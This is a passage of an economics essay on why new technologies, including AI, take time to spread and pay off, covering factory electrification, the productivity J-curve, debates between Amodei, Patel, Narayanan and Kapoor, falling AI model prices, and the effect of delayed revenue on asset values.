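There is plenty of evidence that adoption is getting faster. Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* gives the popular version, based on a chart from Our World in Data. Cars took 74 years to go from about 10% to 90% of American households, telephones 66 years, stoves 54 and colour televisions 19. Golder and Tellis found that the average wait for take-off fell from 18 years for products launched before the Second World War to six for later ones. The dates in Bayus and colleagues' list show a similar drop, from about 19 years for the 15 products launched before 1946 to about nine for the 15 launched since.

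The newest country-level figures also show technologies arriving sooner after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies. The average lag between invention and arrival in a country was 51 years for the telephone, 14 for the personal computer, six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks.

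Comparisons like these exaggerate the trend, because slow adoption of recent technologies has not had time to show up in the data. Fink and colleagues date 4G from 2009 and their data on it end in 2023, so no country could have a measured lag of more than 14 years. The telephone, invented in 1876, had more than a century to reach the slowest countries. Similarly, a product that went on sale in 1984 could count as a success in a study published in 2002 only if it took off within 18 years, and several of the older products took longer.

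*New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (Van den Bulte, 2000) measures adoption speed in a way that doesn't depend on the date of invention or launch. It estimates how long each of 31 electrical household products sold in the United States between 1923 and 1996 took to go from 10% to 90% of its own adoption ceiling. The estimate was 13.8 years for a product that reached 5% of households in 1946 and 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980, which means speed grew by about 2% a year.

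He then found that rising purchasing power, the business cycle, demographic change and the kinds of products on sale accounted for almost all of the variation in speed, and no separate trend remained. Because purchasing power rose over the period, data on 31 products can't establish whether wealth or something else that changed along with it was the cause. Still, the result counts against the idea that consumers have simply become quicker to accept new things. It also implies that adoption could slow if incomes stagnated or unemployment rose.

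Radio does not fit well with the idea that adoption has steadily accelerated. In *Regarding the graph of technological adoption I* (2008), the blogger Jason Kottke reported a ranking by Nicholas Felton, who had charted technology adoption for the New York Times. Radio, available from about 1922, reached 80% of American households faster than anything else on the chart, followed by the microwave oven, video recorder, colour television and mobile phone. Felton admitted that the ranking involved some guesswork, and the internet had not yet reached 80%. But the dates in Bayus and colleagues' list also put radio among the fastest products, with a take-off only four years after the first sales. Radio kept spreading through the Depression, while households were giving up their telephones.

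Van den Bulte found that radio, television and mobile phones, which all required large investments in infrastructure, spread faster than other products once they had reached 5% of households. This is probably because much of the wait came earlier, while companies were building the networks. A single radio transmitter could serve a whole city, so once it was running, each new listener only had to buy a set. Measures that start at 5% or 10% adoption leave out the earlier wait, even though investors have to pay for it.

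Later products can skip much of this construction. An earlier study by Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology faster if they had already adopted its predecessors. It also found that diffusion had sped up markedly since the Second World War, as countries became more alike in education, government, openness to trade and existing technology. One technology's fast spread may owe a great deal to investment in another, as the internet's did to investment in telephone wiring.

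The choice of starting date can change the measured lag by decades for newer products too. Fink and colleagues date the mobile phone from 1973, while Bayus and colleagues start with its commercial launch in 1983. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype and get an average lag of 37 years. Counting from around 1900, when Americans were already driving electric cars, would make the lag more than a century.

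"Adoption" can also mean different things. For 2G, 3G and 4G, Fink and colleagues count everyone a network covers, whether or not they own a phone. By that measure, developing countries use 4G 35% more intensively than advanced economies do. That figure is good evidence that operators have built masts, but it doesn't show how many people bought a phone or paid for data.

Free software makes adoption even easier. Tech Brew notes that Snapchat and the game Pokémon Go introduced hundreds of millions of people to augmented reality, which overlays digital images on a view of the real world, though only a tiny fraction of them had used a device made for it. They already owned phones and could download the apps for free, whereas a household had to buy an early radio before it could listen.

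If 100 million people open a free account and 5% of them then pay $10 a month, the seller takes in $600 million a year. A manufacturer that sells a $200 device to 10 million households in a year takes in $2 billion from a tenth as many adopters.

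## Why do firms take so long to put a working technology to use?

Firms often have to change many other things before a new technology becomes profitable, and they tend to put off those changes while their old equipment still works. American factories began using electric motors around 1883, but motors did not supply half of the power for factory machinery until about 1919. The largest productivity gains came over the following decade. Economists disagree about how much of the delay came from the difficulty of rebuilding factories and how much from electricity being poor value at first. They now have a similar disagreement about AI.

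### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned metal shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

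Manufacturers at first used electric motors only to replace the engine. In the 1890s a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, put motors in its basement, near the engines they replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The motors let the mill draw power from a dam upriver, but power still reached the looms in much the same way. Factories without cheap water power nearby had less reason to switch. In 1891 steam was still cheaper than electricity for plants that used a lot of power.

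Engineers then began dividing machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. By 1892 General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. An idle workshop could stop its motor without affecting the others. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

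The bigger gains came from unit drive, which put a separate motor on each machine. Without overhead shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, install cranes and better lighting, and extend a building without stopping production. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had often raised output by 20%, 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as the belts.

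Some manufacturers understood the main benefit of electricity by 1901, but unit drive did not become the most common arrangement until after the First World War. Cost was part of the reason. Every motor had to be strong enough for its own machine's heaviest load, so unit drive often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive. Toolmakers also still designed most of their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range to unit drive.

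Electricity itself was hard to buy at first. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on power that manufacturers generated themselves. Ten years later, 57% ran on power from utilities, which had grown much larger and charged much less. A new factory could use this power from the start, but few owners of existing factories wanted to scrap equipment that still worked. In 1962, one shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its old-style line shafts.

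Sellers could remove some of these obstacles at their own expense. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. That made electricity easier to adopt, but the company spent more before it earned anything from a new customer.

### Why the gains came in the 1920s

Devine gives figures for both the spread of electric motors and the productivity of manufacturing workers:

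| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 |
| 1909 | Just under 25% | 114 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 |

The use of electric motors grew about as much between 1909 and 1919 as in the following ten years. Yet output per hour rose by only 12% in the first period and by 72% in the second, so the number of motors can't by itself explain the faster growth.

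The economic historian Paul David, whose 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* made this episode famous, attributed the delay to how factories used the motors. Before the 1920s, many firms added motors to plants designed for steam or water power. During the investment boom of the 1920s, they built new factories, often on a single storey, and designed them around unit drive. David and Wright (1999) estimate in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to combined labour and capital) grew by over 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, compared with less than 1% a year in the previous three decades. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a shared cause is more likely than a series of unrelated inventions.

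Electricity was not the only such cause. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, and new laws then kept it low. After 1920, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to other prices than they had been a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, which suited the new factories because one unreliable worker could disrupt the flow of production. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that earlier studies credited electrification with between a quarter and half of the decade's growth in total factor productivity in manufacturing, which leaves at least half to other causes.

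Damron also followed individual cotton mills in North Carolina. The share using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Mills that switched raised their output and productivity relative to mills that didn't, so the slow ones probably lost out by waiting. Steam-powered mills were more likely to switch than water-powered ones, perhaps because the owners of water-powered mills had invested more in their existing sites. Corporations were more likely to switch than partnerships or individual owners, who may have found it harder to raise the money. Being near a hydroelectric plant also made switching more likely, but only within about 30 kilometres. Mills farther away may have had no affordable supply, even if their owners understood the advantages of electricity.

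Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) propose in *Powering Up Productivity* that electricity spread slowly because, for most factories, its benefits at first barely exceeded its costs. They tested this by comparing industries that used a lot of power with industries that used little, in American counties near early hydroelectric plants and in counties farther away. If cheap electricity raised productivity quickly, the power-intensive industries near the plants should have gained the most.

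They had begun to do so by 1900. By 1920, in counties within 70 kilometres of a plant, productivity had grown about 10% faster in industries that used a lot of power than in those that used little, after adjusting for the same difference elsewhere. Within ten years of getting electricity, the high-power industries near the plants had also invested in more equipment and changed their mix of jobs. When the researchers compared industries without regard to location, the familiar long delay reappeared.

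The national delay may therefore combine factories near cheap power, which gained quickly, with factories elsewhere, which had little to gain until the grid reached them. This counts against the idea that firms always need decades to reorganise. But it doesn't explain why productivity rose so much faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s, when motors were spreading just as quickly. Rebuilt factories and more expensive labour better explain the faster growth in the 1920s.

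### Does electricity tell us about later technologies?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied in his 1990 article that it was too soon to be disappointed, because electricity had taken about four decades from the first central power station to have a large effect on manufacturing.

Critics of the comparison pointed out that the price of computing fell more than two thousandfold in the first 45 years of commercial computers, while electricity had no comparable fall. Because computers were so cheap, they soon replaced mechanical calculators, whereas many factories kept their water wheels and steam engines for decades after electric motors became available. On this view, firms had already put computers to their most valuable uses, and later uses added less because they were worthwhile only once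 computing was almost free. If so, waiting longer would not produce a surge in productivity.

David (2000) replied in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that businesses need working computer services, including software, and that looking only at chip speeds exaggerates how quickly those services get cheaper. By one estimate, the price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993. The price of electric power, after inflation, fell by 10% a year between 1912 and 1920, but by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, which David considered the equivalent stage of electrification. On that comparison, computer services were getting cheaper about six times as fast as electricity had, which gives the critics some support.

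His stronger reply was that a machine's price doesn't determine how quickly a firm can use it well. Support, training and the time people spent learning new software could bring a business's total cost of owning a personal computer to ten times the purchase price. Businesses also tended to start with whatever was easiest to organise. Many used their new computers as terminals for an old mainframe, much as the Taftville mill had used its motors to turn shafts.

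David and Wright wrote that the history could justify patience about computers but could not show whether or when a productivity surge would come. Britain's experience is a good reason for caution about the timing. Its national grid came later than the large regional networks in the United States, but its factories then electrified more quickly and had roughly caught up by the end of the 1930s. British firms could copy methods that American firms had spent years working out.

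Other technologies took very different amounts of time. In *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, Edquist and Henrekson (2006) estimated that productivity growth rose substantially about 140 years after the original invention of the steam engine, or 90 years after James Watt's version. For both electricity and information technology, the lag was 40 to 50 years. They found no clear pattern of productivity growth common to all three, so a forecast for AI based on the electric motor alone is hard to defend.

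### Productivity can fall before it rises

A firm may look less productive while it reorganises to use a new technology. Suppose it has 100 workers who each make 100 units a year. It buys a new system and, for one year, takes ten workers off production to redesign the work and train everyone else. Output falls from 10,000 units to 9,000, so output per worker falls from 100 to 90. When the ten return to production, the new system lets every worker make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, from 90 to 115, although the lasting improvement on the old system is only 15%.

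During that first year, the ten workers were producing a valuable new way of working, which official statistics mostly don't count as output. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips and then climbs like the letter J. Statisticians first understate productivity because they leave out most of the complementary investment. Later they overstate its growth because they count the extra output but not the hidden asset that helped produce it.

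The effect may be large. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors adjusted for hidden investment connected with research, software and computer hardware, American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. But nobody can observe these hidden assets directly, so they inferred their value partly from what investors paid for companies that owned a lot of software or did a lot of research. If share prices were too high, some of the assets may not have existed. This makes the J-curve harder to use as evidence against a bubble, because the estimate already assumes that investors valued companies sensibly.

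A dip also doesn't mean a rise will follow. If the redesign in the example had failed, output per worker would still have fallen to 90 in the first year. David warned in 2000 that firms adopting a new technology can spend a lot on methods they later abandon.

Sellers of the technology may be paid before their customers see any benefit, as in the example, where the seller received its money before productivity fell. But the cost of reorganising limits how much customers can buy. If computers cost ten times as much to own as to purchase, a firm with $10 million to spend can afford only $1 million of machines. It may not order more if the promised improvement is slow to appear.

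### When it pays to wait

A firm can also delay because it expects a better version soon. Suppose a firm needs a machine only for the next five years and will buy just one. Today's model costs $100,000 and would save the firm $30,000 a year. Next year's model will cost $70,000 and save $36,000 a year.

Buy now: 5 × $30,000 − $100,000 = $50,000

Wait a year: 4 × $36,000 − $70,000 = $74,000

Today's machine would pay for itself, but the firm ends up $24,000 better off by waiting a year for a cheaper, better one. It loses $30,000 in savings during that year, but then pays $30,000 less for the machine and saves an extra $6,000 in each of the remaining four years. Waiting is still the better choice when future money is discounted at 10% a year.

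If the model after that costs $60,000 and saves $38,000 a year, waiting a second year would leave the firm with 3 × $38,000 − $60,000, or $54,000. The firm should therefore buy next year, because the further improvements would not be worth another year without a machine.

Rapid progress can hold back sales. A manufacturer that promises a much better model next year gives its customers a reason not to buy this year's, and sales may pick up when progress slows. Customers have less reason to wait if a competitor could get ahead in the meantime, or if people need a year of practice before they can use any version well.

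A firm that rents AI by the month should have less reason to wait for a better model, because it can start now and switch when one comes out. But it may still have good reason to delay the complementary investment. If it spends a year building checks and procedures around one model's weaknesses, and the next model doesn't have those weaknesses, much of that work is wasted.

### Is slow diffusion an excuse for weak AI?

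*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI's largest economic effects will take decades, as electricity's did. It argues that invention, product development and adoption each have their own speed limits. Researchers may need experience from real use to improve a system, and in risky settings they can gather it only gradually, as the developers of self-driving cars have found. Product developers have to turn an ability that works most of the time into something customers can rely on. Organisations, professions and laws change slowly even when a good product exists.

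One example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals. When researchers checked its performance in practice, it missed two-thirds of cases. The model relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time the doctor probably suspected an infection. A hospital would have been right to wait for independent tests before buying such a tool.

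Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where mistakes are dangerous and hard to spot, and weaker for work such as programming, where people can easily test and undo the result. AI can also do some of the work of adopting it, which could matter a great deal. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas an electric motor couldn't draw up plans for a new factory.

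In his February 2026 conversation with Patel, Amodei took a position between slow diffusion and instant transformation. He described a fast exponential in what models can do, followed by a second in their diffusion through the economy. He expected AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not without limits. He said large companies have to complete legal and security checks, and their leaders have to decide whether a tool is worth $50 million, explain the decision to managers two levels below them, and then plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. An engineer may also have to change security permissions or rewrite an old program that gets in the way. Amodei said the model could do the rewriting, but somebody still had to tell it to.

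Dario Amodei had a hunch that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was one or two years away. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, and he allowed for a delay of up to five years, though he doubted it would be that long. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept many of the delays he lists. They disagree with him mainly about whether those delays add up to a few years or several decades.

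Patel told Amodei that "diffusion is cope", meaning that slow diffusion is a comforting excuse for models that can't yet do the job. He also argued that AI should be easier to take on than a new employee. An employer takes a risk with each person it hires, but once it has found a good AI model, it can run as many copies as it needs, and the copies can share knowledge. Yet employers still pay people over $50 trillion in wages, by Patel's estimate.

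Of the abilities language models lacked, he was most concerned about learning on the job. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, and are much more valuable after six months than when they start. When he asked models to pick the best clips from a transcript, they did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, but he could not help them make lasting improvements as he could with an employee.

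Amodei agreed that models still lacked some abilities. He said they were not yet reliable enough at operating a computer, which was holding back their use. On OSWorld, a test of that skill, scores had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a little over a year. But he doubted that learning on the job was essential, because a model could take in at once what a person would need days or weeks to read, and coding tools already picked up much of what they needed from a company's existing code. Patel replied that programming was unusual because so much of the necessary knowledge was already written in the code.

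This exchange makes it harder to separate a model's missing abilities from a firm's slow adoption. Patel could ask his editors to write down everything they have learned about his taste, and a model might then do the job well. That would be a complementary investment, like rearranging a factory for unit drive. A model that learned by watching and asking questions would make most of that effort unnecessary. Whether the delay is due to the model or the firm therefore depends on how much preparation the firm can reasonably be expected to do.

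Patel and Amodei also disagreed about whether AI was already making programmers more productive. Patel cited a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei said the benefit inside Anthropic was unmistakable and guessed that coding models were speeding up work by 15% to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. Anthropic sells these tools, so he had an interest in that answer, but he also knew more than most people about how its engineers used them. If his figures were right, a study of earlier models would have missed most of the improvement.

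### What evidence would settle it?

The release of a better model is a good test of what is slowing adoption at companies that have already approved an AI tool, trained their staff and connected the tool to their files. If employees start handing whole jobs to the tool within weeks of the upgrade, the old model's abilities were probably holding them back. If use hardly changes, the obstacle is more likely to be within the companies, or the new abilities may not be the ones they needed.

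A second test would track how much employees use the tool after a large company finishes its legal and security checks. If Amodei is right, use should climb quickly once people can get the tool. If most of them try it and go back to their old methods, approval wasn't the main problem. Comparing large companies with start-ups is less informative, because start-ups often have newer software and do different work. It would be better to compare the same task in both, for the same reason that Fiszbein and colleagues compared similar industries in places with and without cheap power.

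Testing Patel's explanation requires a longer trial. An employer could give an AI system and several new employees the same documents, tasks and feedback for six months. If they perform equally well in the first week but the people are far ahead by the end, the AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. If the AI catches up once someone writes better instructions, the employer had not made a necessary complementary investment.

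The J-curve predicts that firms which spend heavily on redesign and training will at first fall behind similar firms that only bought the software, then overtake them. Well-run firms are more likely both to redesign their work and to do well anyway, so the best evidence would come from giving randomly chosen firms help with the redesign. Firms that are waiting for a better version can be expected to avoid long contracts, especially just before a new release, and to sign up sooner if the seller promises free upgrades.

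These explanations can all be true at once, in different firms or in different departments of the same firm. The North Carolina mills that were slow to electrify had several reasons, and better motors would have dealt with only some of them.

Patel became much more optimistic about capability during 2026. In July 2025 he said on the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040. Early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

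He could change that forecast without giving up his view of diffusion. If firms are slow to use AI mainly because it lacks certain abilities, and it gains them by 2030, firms should adopt it very quickly after that. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, many firms would still take years to reorganise. Mathematics is a poor test of who is right, because AI is unusually easy to put to use there. A computer can check a proof, and a mathematician doesn't need to retrain 3,000 people or pass a compliance review before using the result.

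## Why can heavy use bring in little revenue?

The sellers of a technology may collect little of its value, even when firms have reorganised around it and use it every day. Competitors copy it, prices fall towards cost, and customers keep most of the gain. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the benefits of their innovations as extra profit. The price of a given level of AI capability is falling unusually fast, so AI companies need customers to use far more AI or keep moving to better models. In 2026 many customers did both, and many also looked for cheaper suppliers.

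### What innovators kept

Nordhaus studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He counted only "Schumpeterian profits", meaning profits above the normal return for investing money and taking risks, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). The more of an innovation's gain innovators keep, the more their profits should rise and the less customers should gain from lower prices.

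He estimated that innovators captured about 7% of the gain in the first year, and that these extra profits then shrank by 20% a year as patents expired and rivals imitated or improved on the product. Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society forever, and later money is discounted at 10% a year:

value to society = 100 ÷ 0.10 = $1,000

value to the innovator = 7 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20) = $23

The innovator's share is 2.3%, close to Nordhaus's estimate of 2.2%. If its profits never shrank, it would keep the full 7%.

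Nordhaus then applied his estimates to the technology companies of the late 1990s. If they could keep 90% of the gains from faster innovation, their value should have risen by about $6 trillion, which is close to what the stock market added between 1995 and 2000. With his own estimates, the increase was $400 billion. He suggested that investors may have overestimated how much of the gains these companies could keep.

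The 2% is an average, and the share varies widely by industry. A drug company with a strong patent can keep a large share of the benefit, while better weather forecasting mostly benefits the public. The estimate also depends on Nordhaus's model, because nobody can observe the total benefit of an innovation. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators captured a tiny fraction of the benefit.

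His figure also measures profit above a normal return, not revenue. A company that spends $10 billion on data centres and earns a normal return captures nothing by this measure, even though its investors make money. The estimate is a good reason to doubt forecasts of extraordinary AI profits, but it doesn't imply that AI investments will lose money.

### Where the rest of the value goes

Heavy use can bring in little revenue because buyers keep much of the benefit. Suppose a programmer costs $100 an hour, and an AI model saves an hour of work for $3. The employer keeps $97 of the benefit. If a rival then offers an equally good model for 30 cents and the seller matches that price, the seller's revenue from the saved hour falls by 90%, even though the hour is worth as much as before.

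That price gap is realistic. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model, so any company with enough chips can run it and sell access. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, 14 open-weight models each had at least ten sellers in late 2025. Closed models, which only their owners and approved partners can sell, mostly stayed at their launch prices.

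Leading AI models lost revenue share to newer ones even when their prices held steady. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales on the OpenRouter marketplace from 2024 to 2026 for models that ranked among the most capable tenth at release. After a launch period of about a month, the typical model lost half of its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks and 96% within a year, mostly to newer models from other companies. But total revenue on the marketplace grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year, so the median model still on sale a year later was earning only 8% less. OpenRouter's customers can switch very easily, and large companies with negotiated contracts probably switch more slowly.

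Some AI prices are low because sellers want to grow. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, argues that AI companies' use of a simple price per unit for developers, with no subscription fee, suggests they are putting adoption ahead of short-term profit. They may be able to charge more later. Zhang and colleagues found that two heavily used models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V4 Flash, rose in price once they had established users.

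Other products are free, so their revenue depends on how much advertisers or a paying minority of users will spend. Bernstein and Cummings (*A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, 2026) point out that Google can pay for much of its AI work from advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to raise money from investors. A company with another source of profit can also keep its AI prices low for longer, which makes it harder for competitors to raise theirs.

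AI companies' suppliers may earn the profit instead. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI boom, compares the large AI companies to airlines, which compete fiercely, earn thin margins and depend on other companies for their aircraft (Ma (2026), in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*). Chip makers are better placed for now. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, report that data-centre construction has pushed up the price of memory chips, so their makers can profit even if AI companies don't.

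### The arithmetic of falling prices

The research group Epoch AI measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

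If prices followed, a customer who paid $100 a month for a fixed workload would pay $7.70 a year later, or 92% less. To triple its revenue at that level of capability, the seller would need

3 × 13 = 39 times as much use

Prices fall fastest for new capabilities. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. To triple revenue in a year, a seller would need 225 times as much use at the first rate and about 14 times as much at the second. A seller therefore has to earn most of the money it makes from a new capability very soon after release.

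Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what people pay. Most customers don't hunt for the cheapest model that can pass a particular test. Zhang and colleagues measured prices on OpenRouter, where sellers charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. Their figures imply a much gentler fall:

| What is getting cheaper | Fall in a year | Use needed to triple revenue |
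|---|---|---|
| Reaching a given test score (Roodman and Bye) | 92% | 39 times |
| A token, adjusted for the model's quality (Zhang and colleagues) | 71% | About 10 times |
| The average token that customers bought (Zhang and colleagues) | 17% | 3.6 times |

The average price fell much less than the quality-adjusted price because customers used most of the improvement to get better models rather than smaller bills. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier data. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025.

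This makes a large difference to revenue. Suppose last year's best model cost $1 a task, and this year a much better one costs the same. A customer who switches to the better model triples the seller's revenue by running three times as many tasks. If the customer were instead paying a thirteenth as much per task, tripling revenue would take 39 times as many.

Sellers can count on a premium for better models only while customers have work that needs them. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), prices halved about every 13 months for cheap models and every 19 months for mid-range ones, while flagship models kept a large premium, though new competitors limited it. But many tasks don't need a flagship. On OpenRouter, programmers use models close to the best available, while people translating text use much weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model lost half its share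 of programming use in nine weeks but didn't lose share in translation, where customers had less reason to upgrade.

### When cheaper AI brings in more money

Lower prices also lead people to use more. The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly use responds to price, and revenue rises after a price cut only if the elasticity is above one. If the elasticity, E, stays the same throughout a 13-fold price cut, revenue is multiplied by

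13^(E − 1)

If the price falls to one-thirteenth of its earlier level, revenue falls by 54% when the price elasticity of demand is 0.7. At an elasticity of exactly one, customers use 13 times as much and pay the same in total. Revenue rises by 29% at an elasticity of 1.1 and triples at about 1.43.

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity just above one by comparing daily price changes at companies that sold the same model. Their estimate probably overstates how much the whole market responds to price, because a company that cuts its price takes some customers from its rivals. But daily data miss products that people build only after AI has been cheap for months, so the long-run response could be larger. Zhang and colleagues estimated about 0.7 for the median model, and noted that the true figure could be higher if expensive models have advantages missing from the data.

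*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that demand was not very sensitive to price overall, though people used some very cheap models for far more tasks. This wider use resembles the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. But a seller's revenue halves if use rises fivefold while the price falls tenfold.

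If these estimates are right, price cuts alone would leave revenue roughly unchanged or reduce it. Most revenue growth would have to come from new customers, new kinds of work and upgrades to better models.

### What customers did in 2026

In January, the dating app Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI in 2026. By July its spending had reached an annual rate of $10 million, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. Tinder's chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, did not want another tenfold rise, and the company began moving some users' requests to open-weight models. Kuruvila thought the best models were already good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks, so the company has little reason to pay more for a better model for those tasks.

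The telecom company AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day. It runs about 40% of its AI work on open-weight models and aims to reach 70% within a year. It cut the cost of coding and some other tasks by as much as 56% by sending employees' requests to cheaper models where possible, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026). It plans to hold employees' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic models flat in the coming years (The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*). If closed models' share of AT&T's work fell from 60% to 30% while their prices and AT&T's spending on them stayed the same, its total use of AI would double without bringing the makers of closed models any more revenue.

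In the spring, many companies encouraged heavy use. Technology executives promoted "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, and Meta held an internal competition that rewarded it. By July, companies' bills were rising without a similar gain in productivity, according to *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026). Some of the spring's revenue may therefore have come from experiments that customers will not repeat.

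Suppliers competed hard to keep these customers. One gave the customer-service company Pylon about $1.6 million of free use, according to 锦缎's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), a commentary on a Wall Street Journal report. The legal AI company Harvey uses GLM-5.2, a cheap Chinese model, for routine work, but it still brings Anthropic some revenue because GLM-5.2 calls Anthropic's Fable 5 when a task is too hard.

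In August 2026, open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens passing through a service run by the software company Vercel, their first majority there (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Their share of spending was probably much smaller. If they cost 90% less than closed models, they would account for only about 11% of it. Closed-model companies may have lost more revenue than the open-weight models brought in, because some of those customers would otherwise have paid full price for closed models.

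Such shares can also reverse quickly. On OpenRouter, open-weight models went from about 25% of tokens in January 2025 to 45% in August, then back to 25% by December as popular new closed models came out. Both services mainly attract developers who can easily switch models. Carollo and colleagues cite data showing that fewer than 6% of American consumers who use AI used open models, as did a similarly small share of the businesses covered. But they think the developers may be an early sign of a wider shift. In August 2026, the chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC said that clients were very interested in open-weight models but not yet using them "at scale" (Kulp, 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*).

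Most buyers were still planning to spend more. Firms surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026) expected their AI spending to rise from $1,358 per employee in 2025 to $2,068 in 2026. The bank published those figures in May, before the summer's cost-cutting, and not all of the money will go to companies that sell models. But AI companies' revenue was growing very fast, so some customers were buying more even as others cut costs.

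The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because the leading companies' own models are also getting much cheaper to run at any given level of performance (*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, 2026). That should help OpenAI and Anthropic keep customers. But a customer that stays for a cheaper model will pay less unless it finds more work for AI or harder work that needs a better model.

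## What does a delay of a few years do to the value of an investment?

If customers arrive two years late, an asset that lasts five years can lose almost half its value, while one that lasts thirty years loses less than a fifth. AI chips are short-lived, although their owners and critics disagree about how long they last. Shares in a fast-growing company can also lose much of their value if growth comes late. A company with debts can fail before the revenue arrives, even if its investment was worth making.

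### Chips, railway track and cable ducts

A discounted cash flow valuation divides the cash due in year t by (1 + r)^t, where r is the return investors want, and adds up the results. Suppose an asset costs 100 and lasts n years, investors want a return of 10% a year, and the asset earns the same amount of cash, C, every year. It breaks even if

C = 100 × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

An asset that lasts 5 years has to earn 26.4 a year, and one that lasts 30 years has to earn 10.6. If customers come two years late and the asset ages in the meantime, its owner loses the first two years of cash for good:

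5-year asset: 26.4/1.10 + 26.4/1.10² = 45.8

30-year asset: 10.6/1.10 + 10.6/1.10² = 18.4

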